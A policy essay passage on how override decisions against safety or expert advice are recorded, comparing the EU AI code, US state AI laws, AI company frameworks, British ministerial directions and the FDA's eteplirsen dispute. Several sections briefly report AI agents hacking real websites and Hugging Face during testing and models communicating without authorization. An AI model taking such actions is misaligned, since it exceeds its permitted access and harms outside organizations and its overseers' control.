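The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, but the company must still immediately send an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. The office could therefore have the chief executive's reasons on June 1, the day of the release. The company would be notifying the office rather than requesting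 approval, and the notice would arrive too late for the office to object before the release.

Companies must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. An override seems to count as one. But companies don't have to keep this information in one place, and they may compile it after the office asks. An account that an executive writes after an accident is much less useful than one she signed before the release, because by then she knows which risks she needs to explain away.

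The public gets less information, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level results and safeguards, but the code does not require the reasons for proceeding.

The code is more specific than the American laws about who should be responsible for risk. A company meets this part of the code if, among other things, it has a board committee or independent body that oversees risk and an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or product development. OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. If she were also the executive who monitored risk, OpenAI would not fit this arrangement. It could assign the monitoring role to someone else or argue that its structure works equally well.

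The European Commission also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as allowing staff to challenge decisions, acting on internal reports and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These are examples rather than separate obligations. EU whistleblower law gives stronger protection to workers who report breaches of the AI Act.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code |
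|---|---|---|---|
| Main document at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Unredacted report to the AI Office |
| Reasons for going ahead | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Staff advice that executives rejected | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned, though the report must describe how the company decided |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
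| Channel from staff to directors | Anonymous, with quarterly reports | None | Encouraged, without a fixed schedule |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The AI Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the largest fine would be €300 million. Such a company could treat California's $1 million fine as a minor expense, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

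The AI Office is small for this job. Soares reported that it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organizations. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The act might not cover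 the attack on Hugging Face, because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market and OpenAI's models carried out the attack during internal testing.

On December 4, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations. In an investigation of OpenAI, the European Commission could demand the emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. It would then know much better than the public whether the executives had overruled a safety recommendation.

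### Who decides at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable, so their wording about decisions now has legal consequences. Microsoft's is the clearest of these four, because under it staff make a written recommendation before executives decide. Microsoft would therefore breach its framework if it released a covered model without any recommendation, but not if executives rejected the recommendation.

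Google's current framework does not name the final decision-maker, although an earlier version from 2025 named internal councils that would review the company's plans for dangerous models. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns owners to particular risks but does not specify what happens if an owner opposes a release.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Promise to record rejected advice |
|---|---|---|
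| Google | Not named | None |
| Meta | A leadership team | None |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance | None, though staff put their recommendation in writing |
| xAI | Not named | None |

Microsoft's process would leave the best evidence of an override, since an investigator could compare the recommendation with what the company did. At Google and xAI, an investigator would first have to find out who had the authority to decide. A regulator can also enforce Microsoft's rule more easily, so other companies have little incentive to copy it.

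### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over the duty to follow a published framework arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards its framework required. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cyber abilities. The Midas Project argued that this rating required protections against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. Fortune reported the allegation and OpenAI's response.

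OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these protections only when a model had both High cyber abilities and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had not found such autonomy in indirect tests, and it said the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported this conclusion.

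If this account is accurate, the release was not an override, because OpenAI's advisers agreed with it, but it may still have been noncompliant. A company that interprets an unclear rule in its own favor when it releases a model weakens the rule almost as much as one that ignores it. The advisers who judged the model had also helped to apply the framework. But OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, so the Midas Project could challenge it. If an executive had privately rejected advice, the group would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

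The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only that office can seek civil penalties when a developer breaks its published framework, so outsiders who find a possible violation can do little more than publicize it and hope the office acts.

### Letters from members of Congress

On August 10, 2026, members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about the three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and repeated several questions, including whether "internal or external actors had warned the company" of such an incident.

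He also wanted to know Anthropic's rules for when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to the government. OpenAI's experience shows why such rules matter. According to the letter, OpenAI had acknowledged that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorization in late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. A record of overrides would not have captured that failure, because no recommendation had reached an executive.

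Anthropic says its earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside firm involved in the evaluations, had seen unusual activity before then. He set a September 15 deadline for full answers. Anthropic had by then committed to further investigation and an independent review by METR.

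Members of Congress can use a letter to ask about an override more directly than any of the three sets of disclosure rules would require, but the letter has no legal force. A company can answer selectively, and individual members cannot compel it to hand over documents, though a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. The EU code would have helped more quickly if it applied to these incidents. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, describe the chain of events, and later analyze the root cause. A good analysis would include any warnings that staff had ignored, although the code does not explicitly require this.

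### Federal bills and other proposals

Congress could replace these state laws with one national rule. In October 2026, The Next Web reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico had published. The draft would have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to revise that wording. It would also have let the government block a model only if a court was persuaded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not have needed a license. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

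That last provision could matter more for overrides than the power to block a model. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the whole law without replacing its employee protections, safety staff in California would no longer be guaranteed an anonymous channel to directors.

Other bills address parts of the problem. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report AI dangers or violations to federal authorities or their employers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal the same year would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying advanced models. Soares reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, lawmakers also proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. An executive could still reject staff advice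 to shut one down.

Most published proposals would give staff another way to raise concerns, or move the decision to someone else, rather than require companies to disclose overrides. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for an anonymous process for raising concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. California adopted the first part of this idea. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Apollo Research proposed an independent deployment board that would take the decision away from the chief executive altogether.

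A disclosure rule would be a smaller change. A legislature could require a company to notify the regulator before acting against a written safety recommendation about a severe risk. The notice would have to include the recommendation, the reasons for overriding it and the name of the person who decided. In the hypothetical case, the chief executive would send this notice on May 28. The release would not need the regulator's approval, but the regulator could use the four days to ask questions or, if it had the power, order a delay.

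### The case against disclosing overrides

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A record of a dispute about safeguards may describe an unreleased product, test methods or a weakness that engineers have not fixed. If the hypothetical company announced on June 1 that its cyberattack filters often failed, criminals would learn which model to use. California and New York already let companies redact public documents to protect trade secrets and security, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. A heavily redacted override record might reveal only that a disagreement had occurred.

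A confidential filing avoids most of these problems but creates a smaller one, because a regulator that stored detailed descriptions of many companies' unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target for hackers. The regulator could reduce this risk by accepting a short notice first and then inspecting the technical details at the company.

The burden of reporting is a more serious objection. Hochul wrote that New York's original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism would also apply to a law that required companies to report every disagreement about safety, though she was not writing about overrides. Staff at a large developer might object to hundreds of small decisions a year, and an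 AI safety team of 38 people in Brussels could not read all the objections carefully.

A narrower rule, requiring a record only when executives reject a formal safety recommendation, would be manageable. If a safety team made 200 such recommendations a year and executives rejected 5 percent, the company would have to write ten records. But companies could evade this rule by keeping advice informal. A sensible compromise would be to make executives answer every written safety objection inside the company, but send the regulator only those about severe risks. Auditors could check a sample of the rest.

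Disclosure could also mislead people who compare companies by the number of overrides they report. A developer that reported ten might have reckless executives or an unusually frank safety team. Reporting none could mean that executives always follow their staff's advice, or that staff have learned not to give any that executives would reject. Regulators would need to read the recommendations and talk to the people who wrote them before they could tell these companies apart.

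## British ministers who overrule their officials in writing

A British minister who wants to spend public money over the formal objection of her department's most senior official must order the official in writing to go ahead. The government normally publishes this order, called a ministerial direction, along with the official's objection, and the two letters together form a complete record of the override. The objections concern spending rather than safety, but ministers have signed directions for decades, and some of the people involved have since explained what effect the letters had.

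### From an objection to a direction

The rules are in *Managing Public Money*, the handbook for government spending from HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The Treasury appoints the permanent secretary who heads each department as that department's accounting officer. Accounting officers work for their minister, but they answer personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money.

An accounting officer must check significant proposals against four standards. Regularity means the spending has a legal basis, Treasury approval and room in the budget. Propriety means it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations. Value for money means it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Feasibility means the department can carry out the proposal properly and on time with the resources it has.

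If a proposal fails any of these tests, the official first tries to change it so that it passes. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written direction and say which standard the proposal fails. A minister who gives the direction orally must promptly confirm it in writing. The Treasury's "acid test" is whether the official could justify the spending if asked to.

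Once the minister has signed, the official must carry out the order "without further ado". The official also promptly sends the letters and other relevant papers to four recipients: the Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs examine government spending; the committee of MPs that oversees the department; the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office; and the Treasury Officer of Accounts. The letters then go on the government's website unless the public interest requires secrecy. A confidential direction still goes to the same four, with an estimate of when the department can publish it.

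Suppose an official considers a £50 million scheme poor value. If she lets it through without a written direction from the minister, MPs can later summon her and make her defend it as her own judgment. If she obtains a direction, she can answer that she advised against it, and the minister has to defend the decision. She is still responsible for trying to bring the policy up to standard as soon as possible, and a direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful.

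These rules give the adviser more power than safety staff have at the AI companies. The official decides when a record is necessary, and she should not proceed until the minister signs it. OpenAI's published rules do not give its Safety Advisory Group the power to hold up a release until an executive signs a rejection of its advice. But Parliament does not have to approve the minister's decision. It gets the letters after the minister has decided, and the department can spend the money without waiting for a reaction.

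### The Pergau dam

In 1991, Tim Lankester, the head of Britain's overseas aid agency, sent a formal note to Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, about the Pergau dam, which Britain had agreed to help fund in Malaysia. The agency's economists had estimated that the project would cost £100 million more than necessary, and Lankester wrote that he would need a direction to proceed. He objected only because it was "wildly expensive", not because he thought it improper or outside the rules. Slack (2012) bases this account on an interview with Lankester and on Hurd's memoirs.

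Hurd made what he called "quick enquiries" and learned that Margaret Thatcher had committed Britain to the project in a 1988 letter to Malaysia's prime minister. He consulted her successor, John Major, and told Lankester to continue. His main reason was that a British prime minister had made a promise, and he also worried about offending the Malaysian leader.

The direction attracted little attention until 1993, when a National Audit Office report revealed it. Further questioning showed that the original arrangement had been linked to an arms deal, contrary to British aid policy. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenged the aid in court, and the court ruled it unlawful because Pergau was not economically sound. Ministers had long assumed that, to fund a project, they only had to believe it would support development.

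The record helped outsiders challenge the decision years later, but it did not make Hurd more careful when he signed. He later wrote that it had been "a mistake to act so quickly". He thought that if he had called a meeting and asked for the papers, the link to arms sales would have come out and the department's lawyers might have raised the legal problem. Lankester said that, in light of the ruling, he should also have objected on grounds of propriety.

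Hurd signed his direction when he could expect the letters to stay secret. Only about half a dozen directions from the 1980s became public. According to Lankester, the controversy led the government to decide to publish future directions and inform the Comptroller and Auditor General of them. A minister who signs one today has more reason than Hurd did to expect critics to read it.

### Kids Company

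Kids Company was a charity that supported vulnerable young people, mainly in London and Bristol. It received at least £42 million in central government grants, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015). In April 2015, the British government's Cabinet Office gave it a full year's funding, £4.3 million, in one payment. Within weeks the charity asked for more.

Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, set out his objection in a letter on June 26. He wrote that the charity had not met the conditions it accepted in April, and that its record gave him "limited confidence" that it would carry out its restructuring plan. He concluded that another £3 million would not be value for money. *Ministers at odds with top Cabinet Office official Richard Heaton over £3m* (Foster, 2015) quotes the letter at length.

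Two ministers, Letwin and Hancock (2015), replied three days later in *Kids Company*. They acknowledged Heaton's doubts but took confidence from the charity's promises to change its leadership, management and governance. They believed these changes gave it "a realistic prospect of long-term viability", and they attached conditions to the money. Heaton later told MPs that the ministers had quite reasonably seen the grant as "a punt that was worth funding", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015).

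The government published the letters on July 16 and paid the money on July 30, so anyone could read Heaton's warning while ministers still had two weeks to change their minds. The ministers went ahead with the payment, and no one who read the letters had the power to stop them.

On the day of the payment, the police announced an investigation into allegations of abuse involving Kids Company, a children's charity. The trustees decided to close it because they no longer expected to secure enough income, and it filed for insolvency on August 12. The government asked for £2.1 million back. In *Firm direction*, Freeguard quoted a colleague at the Institute for Government, a think tank, who saw the charity's troubles as "rapid vindication" of Heaton's request. That gives Heaton a little too much credit, because he had doubted the charity's management, whereas the police announcement set off the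 closure. Nobody therefore knows whether the restructuring would have worked.

The letters made it easy to assign responsibility. In February 2016, a committee of MPs concluded that Letwin should not have overruled Heaton (Foster (2016), in *Kids Company collapse*). But the £3 million was only about 7 percent of what the charity had received from central government. Although officials had worried about its finances since 2002, none had requested a direction before June 2015.

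### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022, the government prepared to announce that it would send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would take responsibility for their claims. The partnership would initially cost £120 million (Dunton, 2022, *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*). Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's permanent secretary, reviewed the partnership against the four standards and found it regular, proper and feasible.

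In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel*, Rycroft (2022) wrote that he could not confirm the scheme would be value for money. It would save money only if it discouraged people from entering Britain illegally, he wrote, and the evidence that it would was "highly uncertain". He added that the scheme might still work, and that it was "entirely appropriate" for the home secretary to decide to go ahead.

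Priti Patel, the home secretary, answered the same day, April 13. She accepted that nobody could accurately model the deterrent effect in advance but thought it would be "imprudent" to let this delay the policy. In *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft*, Patel (2022) argued that without action more people would die and the cost of the asylum system, already more than £1.5 billion a year, would keep rising. She and Rycroft agreed about the evidence but disagreed about how much of it a minister needs before spending the money.

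Patel announced the scheme the next day, and the letters appeared two days after that. In *What the Home Secretary’s Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, the lawyer Green (2022) explained that the direction meant the most senior official was concerned enough to want Patel "to own the decision". It did not mean that the policy was wrong, unworkable or unlawful. Patel replied within a day, so any serious attempt to change her mind probably happened earlier and does not appear in the letters.

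Rycroft (2023) told two parliamentary committees that the 2022 direction also covered a further £100 million that Britain had paid Rwanda in April 2023 and another £50 million that it expected to pay in the following financial year. Under the Treasury's current rules, an official should consider whether a new direction is needed when circumstances change, but the official makes that judgment.

The Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that sending people to Rwanda would be unlawful, and a new government canceled the scheme in July 2024, before it had forcibly removed anyone there. The new home secretary told Parliament that the policy had cost £700 million. Rycroft (2024) explained that this figure included the direct costs of the partnership, preparations for flights, and the cost of implementing a related immigration law.

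In both the Pergau and Rwanda cases, the official objected to the cost, the minister overruled him, and a court then found a legal problem. The letters accurately recorded the officials' advice, but the officials had not raised the legal problem, which did the most damage.

### How often ministers sign directions

Foster reported that the Institute for Government had counted 50 directions between 1990 and 2013, almost three-quarters of them about value for money. Freeguard put the total from 1990 to the summer of 2015 at 55. In the table, the figures for years up to 2010 are Slack's, and those for 2018 to 2020 are the Institute's, taken from Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). The entries for 2011 to 2014 and 2021 to 2026 come from the government's online list, *Ministerial Directions*, which has no annual totals.

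| Year | Directions | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 5 | Close election |
| 2009 | 9 | Recession and bank rescues |
| 2010 | 5 | Election and change of government |
| 2011–2014 | None published | Cuts in public spending |
| 2018 | 7 | Preparations for Brexit |
| 2019 | 5 | Preparations for Brexit |
| 2020 | 19 | Pandemic |
| 2021–2026 | At least one published each year | Includes the Rwanda scheme in 2022 |

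Most of the directions issued in the peak year of 2020 concerned support for businesses during lockdowns, and the business secretary, Alok Sharma, accounted for six published in June alone. Other directions let departments exceed their spending limits. The government had to create the support programmes in a hurry, and officials could not vouch for their value. Officials could be right to object even if Sharma was right to go ahead, so the peak does not mean that ministers had become reckless.

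HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* includes guidance on using directions to let urgent spending proceed. In such cases the official and the minister may both want the direction, which then serves more to authorise the spending than to record an objection. Durrant (2021), also of the Institute for Government, thought the surge in directions might be understandable in a crisis but warned ministers not to make a habit of them.

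The published counts also omit confidential directions. When asked in Parliament whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, Murray (2026) replied in *Ministerial Powers* that the Treasury does not publish this information. The Public Accounts Committee should know the number, since officials must send it confidential directions too, but outside researchers cannot count them.

### Plans that ministers dropped

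A more serious limitation is that the counts omit cases where a minister reads a draft objection and drops the plan, which is the outcome a system meant to prevent bad decisions should produce. The public gets no letters in these cases, whereas it normally gets two when a minister signs a direction.

The number of published directions doesn't show how often officials' warnings change ministers' plans. Suppose that officials privately warn ministers about 30 plans in one year, and ministers drop or fix 27 and sign directions for the other three. The next year, officials warn about only three plans, and ministers sign directions for all of them. Both years end with three published directions. The total could also be three if officials had doubts about 30 plans but kept quiet about 27.

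A fall in the number of written overrides could mean that ministers have become more afraid of publicity and dropped more plans, or that officials have become more timid. A low number of reported overrides at an AI company is equally ambiguous.

The main evidence of deterrence therefore comes from people who know the system. Durrant wrote that ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or unworkable "will normally decide to pursue other options". The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) says the threat of a direction "can prevent poor decisions", though the auditors thought officials were not using it effectively. Peter Riddell, then chief executive of the Institute for Government, described "a long period of vigorous argument" between the official and the minister before a direction.

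These statements are general, and the people who made them had reason to believe in a system they studied, audited or hoped to improve. Heaton gave MPs a more specific example. Ministers wanted to keep funding the charity Kids Company, but before the Cabinet Office approved a £4.3 million grant in early 2015, Heaton doubted that it would meet the Treasury's standards. He considered asking for a direction. Instead, his department attached two demanding conditions to the grant: the charity had to measure its results properly, and to show within six months that it could survive financially.

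The prospect of failing the Treasury's tests therefore changed that grant, but did not improve it enough. The department paid the whole sum at once because the charity, Kids Company, might otherwise have gone bankrupt, and the charity then missed conditions it had agreed to. No minister issued a direction, so there was no letter to publish. MPs learned that Heaton had considered asking for one only because Kids Company collapsed and they questioned him. If the charity had survived, his doubts would probably have stayed private.

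Ministers also want to hear about objections early. John Denham, who issued two directions over officials' objections as communities secretary in 2010, told Slack that ministers need fair warning so that they can look into the problem. He said he had considered his official's argument that a plan to reorganize local councils would cost too much, but went ahead anyway. He also defended spending £7.9 million on renovating Blackpool Tower. He said "there is no point having a democracy if ministers are unable" to decide that civil servants are wrong. On this view, a minister who considers an objection and then overrules it in writing is using the system as intended.

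Researchers could measure deterrence better if officials kept a confidential log of each time they told a minister that a plan would fail one of the four tests, and what the minister did next. An auditor could then publish the totals without revealing the plans. The government has taken a smaller step and now requires accounting officers to write an assessment of each project in its major projects portfolio and publish a summary. But a summary of an approved plan need not mention an earlier version that the official persuaded the minister to abandon.

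### Why officials hold back

The prospect of a direction can deter a minister only if the minister believes that the official will ask for one. In 2016, the National Audit Office found that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because people saw this as damaging to a civil servant's career. An official needs the minister's trust every day but may face the Public Accounts Committee only a few times a year. The auditors concluded that officials had weaker incentives to protect taxpayers' money than to satisfy ministers.

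Some very expensive projects went ahead without a direction even though officials had concerns about their value. Public Sector Executive (2016) cites two of the auditors' examples: a failed plan for regional fire control centers, which cost £635 million, and a national computer program for the health service, which cost £11.4 billion. The same year, the Public Accounts Committee complained that directions were "few and far between" and that Parliament was therefore not hearing about officials' concerns (Wired-Gov's *New measures needed to safeguard scrutiny of public spending*).

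Directions were so rare that asking for one was a dramatic act. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, called it the "nuclear option". Heaton told MPs that he had never asked for one before Kids Company and so had "no muscle memory of how these things work". He knew that the prime minister favored the charity and that he would need robust grounds for asking. He denied that politics had unduly influenced him or that ministers had pressured him, and he asked for a direction a few months later. Still, if officials need especially strong grounds to object to a prime minister's favorite project, they will object to it less often than to an ordinary one.

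Officials can also avoid a confrontation by writing a justification themselves. In October 2012, Kids Company lost a competition for grants from the education department, and ministers there wanted to look for another way to fund it. Chris Wormald, the permanent secretary, asked his staff for a "public interest case" to establish whether this was a reasonable option to put to ministers. He approved the case, ministers chose to fund the charity, and he told MPs that he had never considered a direction. He may have been right that the grant met the standards, but the document gave reasons for going ahead and left him, not the ministers, to defend the decision to the committee.

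### Why officials ask for protection

Other officials may ask for a direction when they have only mild doubts. According to Riddell, permanent secretaries want "protection" when they appear in front of a committee of MPs. He expected requests to increase as the Public Accounts Committee became more aggressive. Slack attributes some of the directions in 2009 and 2010 to officials who expected a change of government and did not want the new ministers to blame them.

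A direction only partly protects an official. Lankester warned that it "doesn't let you off", and recalled that MPs gave him a hard time over Pergau because they thought his department had mishandled the project in other ways. But even partial protection is worth having, and it is easier to ask for once directions are common. Francis Maude, a minister in the government that took office in 2010, was relaxed about officials requesting more directions. He had been surprised that they requested so few under the previous government, and thought ministers should be prepared to defend what they do.

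A minister who received a direction request for every risky plan would soon treat it as routine paperwork, and neither she nor Parliament would learn much from it about how worried her official was. Officials distort the record both when they withhold serious objections for fear of the minister and when they add minor ones for fear of Parliament.

Publication may also affect which objection an official writes down. Calling a plan improper comes close to an accusation, while calling it poor value only questions the minister's judgment. That might help explain why most directions concern value for money, although poor value may simply be the most common problem. Officials also soften their letters. Heaton praised the charity's good work, and Rycroft told Patel that she was entitled to proceed. Both may have meant it, but they also knew that they would have to keep working with the ministers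 and that journalists would read the letters.

The Treasury's rules leave some room for frank advice because the published objection can be short. The official must name the standard the plan fails and send Parliament the papers she considers relevant, but she need not publish every draft or conversation that led to the letter. If MPs later ask about the decision, she explains the minister's course of action. The Treasury says this respects ministers' right to frank advice and protects internal debate, but it also means Parliament may never learn how strongly the official argued.

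The National Audit Office wanted to make objecting less of a personal risk for officials. It proposed that the Cabinet Office give more weight to protecting public money when appraising permanent secretaries, and that officials explicitly sign off on major projects at set stages. The required assessments of major projects partly follow this advice. An official who has to assess every such project in writing can give one a bad assessment without seeming to single out the minister. But a £3 million grant like the last one to Kids Company would not normally count as a major project, so the official would still have to decide alone whether to raise a formal objection.

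## Drug approvals in which the US regulator's leaders overruled their reviewers

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists review each new drug, and the managers above them decide whether to approve it. When a manager overrules the reviewers and approves a drug, the agency normally publishes a file containing both sides' written opinions. Unlike a British official, who can require a ministerial direction, a reviewer cannot make a superior sign an order before the decision takes effect. But the FDA's files are far more detailed than the ministers' letters, and later trials have tested some of the disagreements in them.

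### What reviewers may put in the file

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, covers every significant decision the agency makes. According to the text published by FindLaw, the file on each decision must contain the recommendations of the individual employees who handled the matter and "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution".

Anyone who works on a matter may add a signed memo with their own views. The memo must cover only the factual, scientific and legal issues and avoid intemperate remarks and personnel complaints. Nobody may alter or remove a signed memo, so an author who changes their mind must write a new document, and a manager who disagrees with a review must answer it in a separate memo. OpenAI's framework does not give individual employees a similar right.

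The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to publish these files within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, and usually a summary within 48 hours. The summary must note disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them, and explain any decision to reject the reviewers' conclusions. The law also bars managers from altering a scientific review once it is final, but they could still press a reviewer to soften a draft.

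These publication rules cover only approvals, so the public gets no such file when a leader rejects a drug that the reviewers wanted to approve. In 2025 the FDA began publishing more of its rejection letters, but these letters explain the agency's reasons to the company and need not mention that staff disagreed.

FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2025) also allows an employee of the drug center to support, or "align" with, a decision that differs from their own recommendation, as long as the decision-maker considered every perspective. A reader has to look at the individual reviews to find out how many people recommended something else.

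An employee who still objects can appeal, first to the next manager up and eventually to the director of the center. If the consequences for public health are serious enough, the director can appoint an advisory panel. The last appeal is to the commissioner's office, where a board checks whether the center heard the employee and considered all the evidence, but does not judge who is right about the science. The commissioner then decides whether to send the dispute back to the center.

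### Twelve boys and a small amount of protein

The best-documented dispute concerned eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which affects about one in 3,600 boys. Boys with the disease have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, so they lose the ability to walk and die young of heart or lung failure. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help about 13 percent of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

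In the main trial, eight patients received one of two doses of the drug and four received a placebo. After 24 weeks, the drug had shown no effect on the trial's main measurement, how far a boy could walk in six minutes. All 12 then took the drug for years. Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the application, wrote that the course of their disease could not be distinguished from that of untreated patients outside the trial (Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*).

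The case for the drug therefore came to depend on dystrophin. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on an indirect measure, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then study the drug further. A 2013 paper had reported large increases in dystrophin, but the results were much less favorable when three pathologists reread the images without knowing which patients they came from.

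Better tests found that after 180 weeks the boys had on average 0.93 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin. In a second study, researchers compared muscle samples from 12 boys before and after 48 weeks of treatment. Dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 percent of normal, depending on how the researchers treated levels too low to measure.

Nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needed, though some experts had proposed a minimum of about 10 percent of normal. The drug raised dystrophin levels by 0.3 percent of normal, which Unger compared to clearing a thirty-second of an inch of snow from a sidewalk under 10 inches. The review team unanimously recommended rejecting the drug, and Unger and his superior, John Jenkins, agreed.

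An advisory committee of outsiders met in April 2016, before the second study's results were available. More than 50 people registered to speak, and Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval. The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. The consumer representative and the two patient representatives were among the six who voted in favor.

### Woodcock's written reasons

Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug center, overruled them all in a memo dated July 14. She conceded that the company's program had been "seriously deficient" and that the amount of dystrophin was far below what everyone had hoped. But she found no evidence in earlier research that the protein was useless below some threshold. A small increase might let a boy walk for another six months or a year, which would matter a great deal to him even if it did not change his diagnosis.

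She also found that among the boys who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined more slowly on a test of everyday movements. Unger ran his own analysis and was not persuaded. Finally, Woodcock argued that the law allowed more flexibility for a fatal childhood disease with no approved treatment, especially as the drug had seemed fairly safe. She called her decision "the greatest flexibility possible for FDA".

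This memo is a better override record than anything the AI companies have published. It sets out the reviewers' main objections, answers them and names the person who decided. However, it leaves out a consideration that Woodcock raised elsewhere. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reports that she told the appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. This troubled the commissioner, Robert Califf, who asked Woodcock about it. BioPharma Dive reported that he concluded she had based her decision wholly on the science. The public might never have learned of her remark without the appeal.

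Woodcock also wrote her reasons long after she had begun to make up her mind. She told the board she had leaned toward approval since 2014. On May 4, 2016, before she had seen even drafts of the reviewers' final reviews, she told them she had reached a different conclusion. The duty to write reasons gave critics something to answer, but most had given up by the time she circulated a draft of her memo in July. Only Jenkins criticized its reasoning in any depth. One reviewer who knew the research on dystrophin well and could have contributed a lot said nothing because the decision seemed final.

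### Unger's appeal

Unger appealed on July 18. He argued that Woodcock had to explain why a nearly undetectable amount of protein was likely to help, but had not. Patients would face risks, such as infections from the catheters used for weekly infusions, in return for an uncertain benefit. He also feared that approval would suggest that "political pressure and even intimidation" guided the FDA's decisions.

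The board, chaired by acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, found that Unger had an adequate chance to make his case, as he himself had conceded. It advised against sending the dispute back to Woodcock, which it thought would be futile. But it found her early involvement "troubling" and feared this "could have chilled scientific debate". A member of the review team told the board anonymously that at least two colleagues had left or were leaving after the dispute and the outside pressure.

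The board also found a gap in the rules, which were written on the assumption that a center director would settle other people's disputes. In this case, Woodcock was the only person who had reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged Califf to examine the science himself or ask a panel of experts to examine it. In a separate comment, Borio wrote that the data did not justify accelerated approval.

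Califf upheld Woodcock on September 16. He wrote that overruling a center director would be appropriate only if the available data "could not" support her decision. In November he said he had treated the matter as procedural because a political appointee should not be "delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)). His concern was sensible, since the president appoints the commissioner, but his deference meant that nobody above Woodcock would decide the scientific question.

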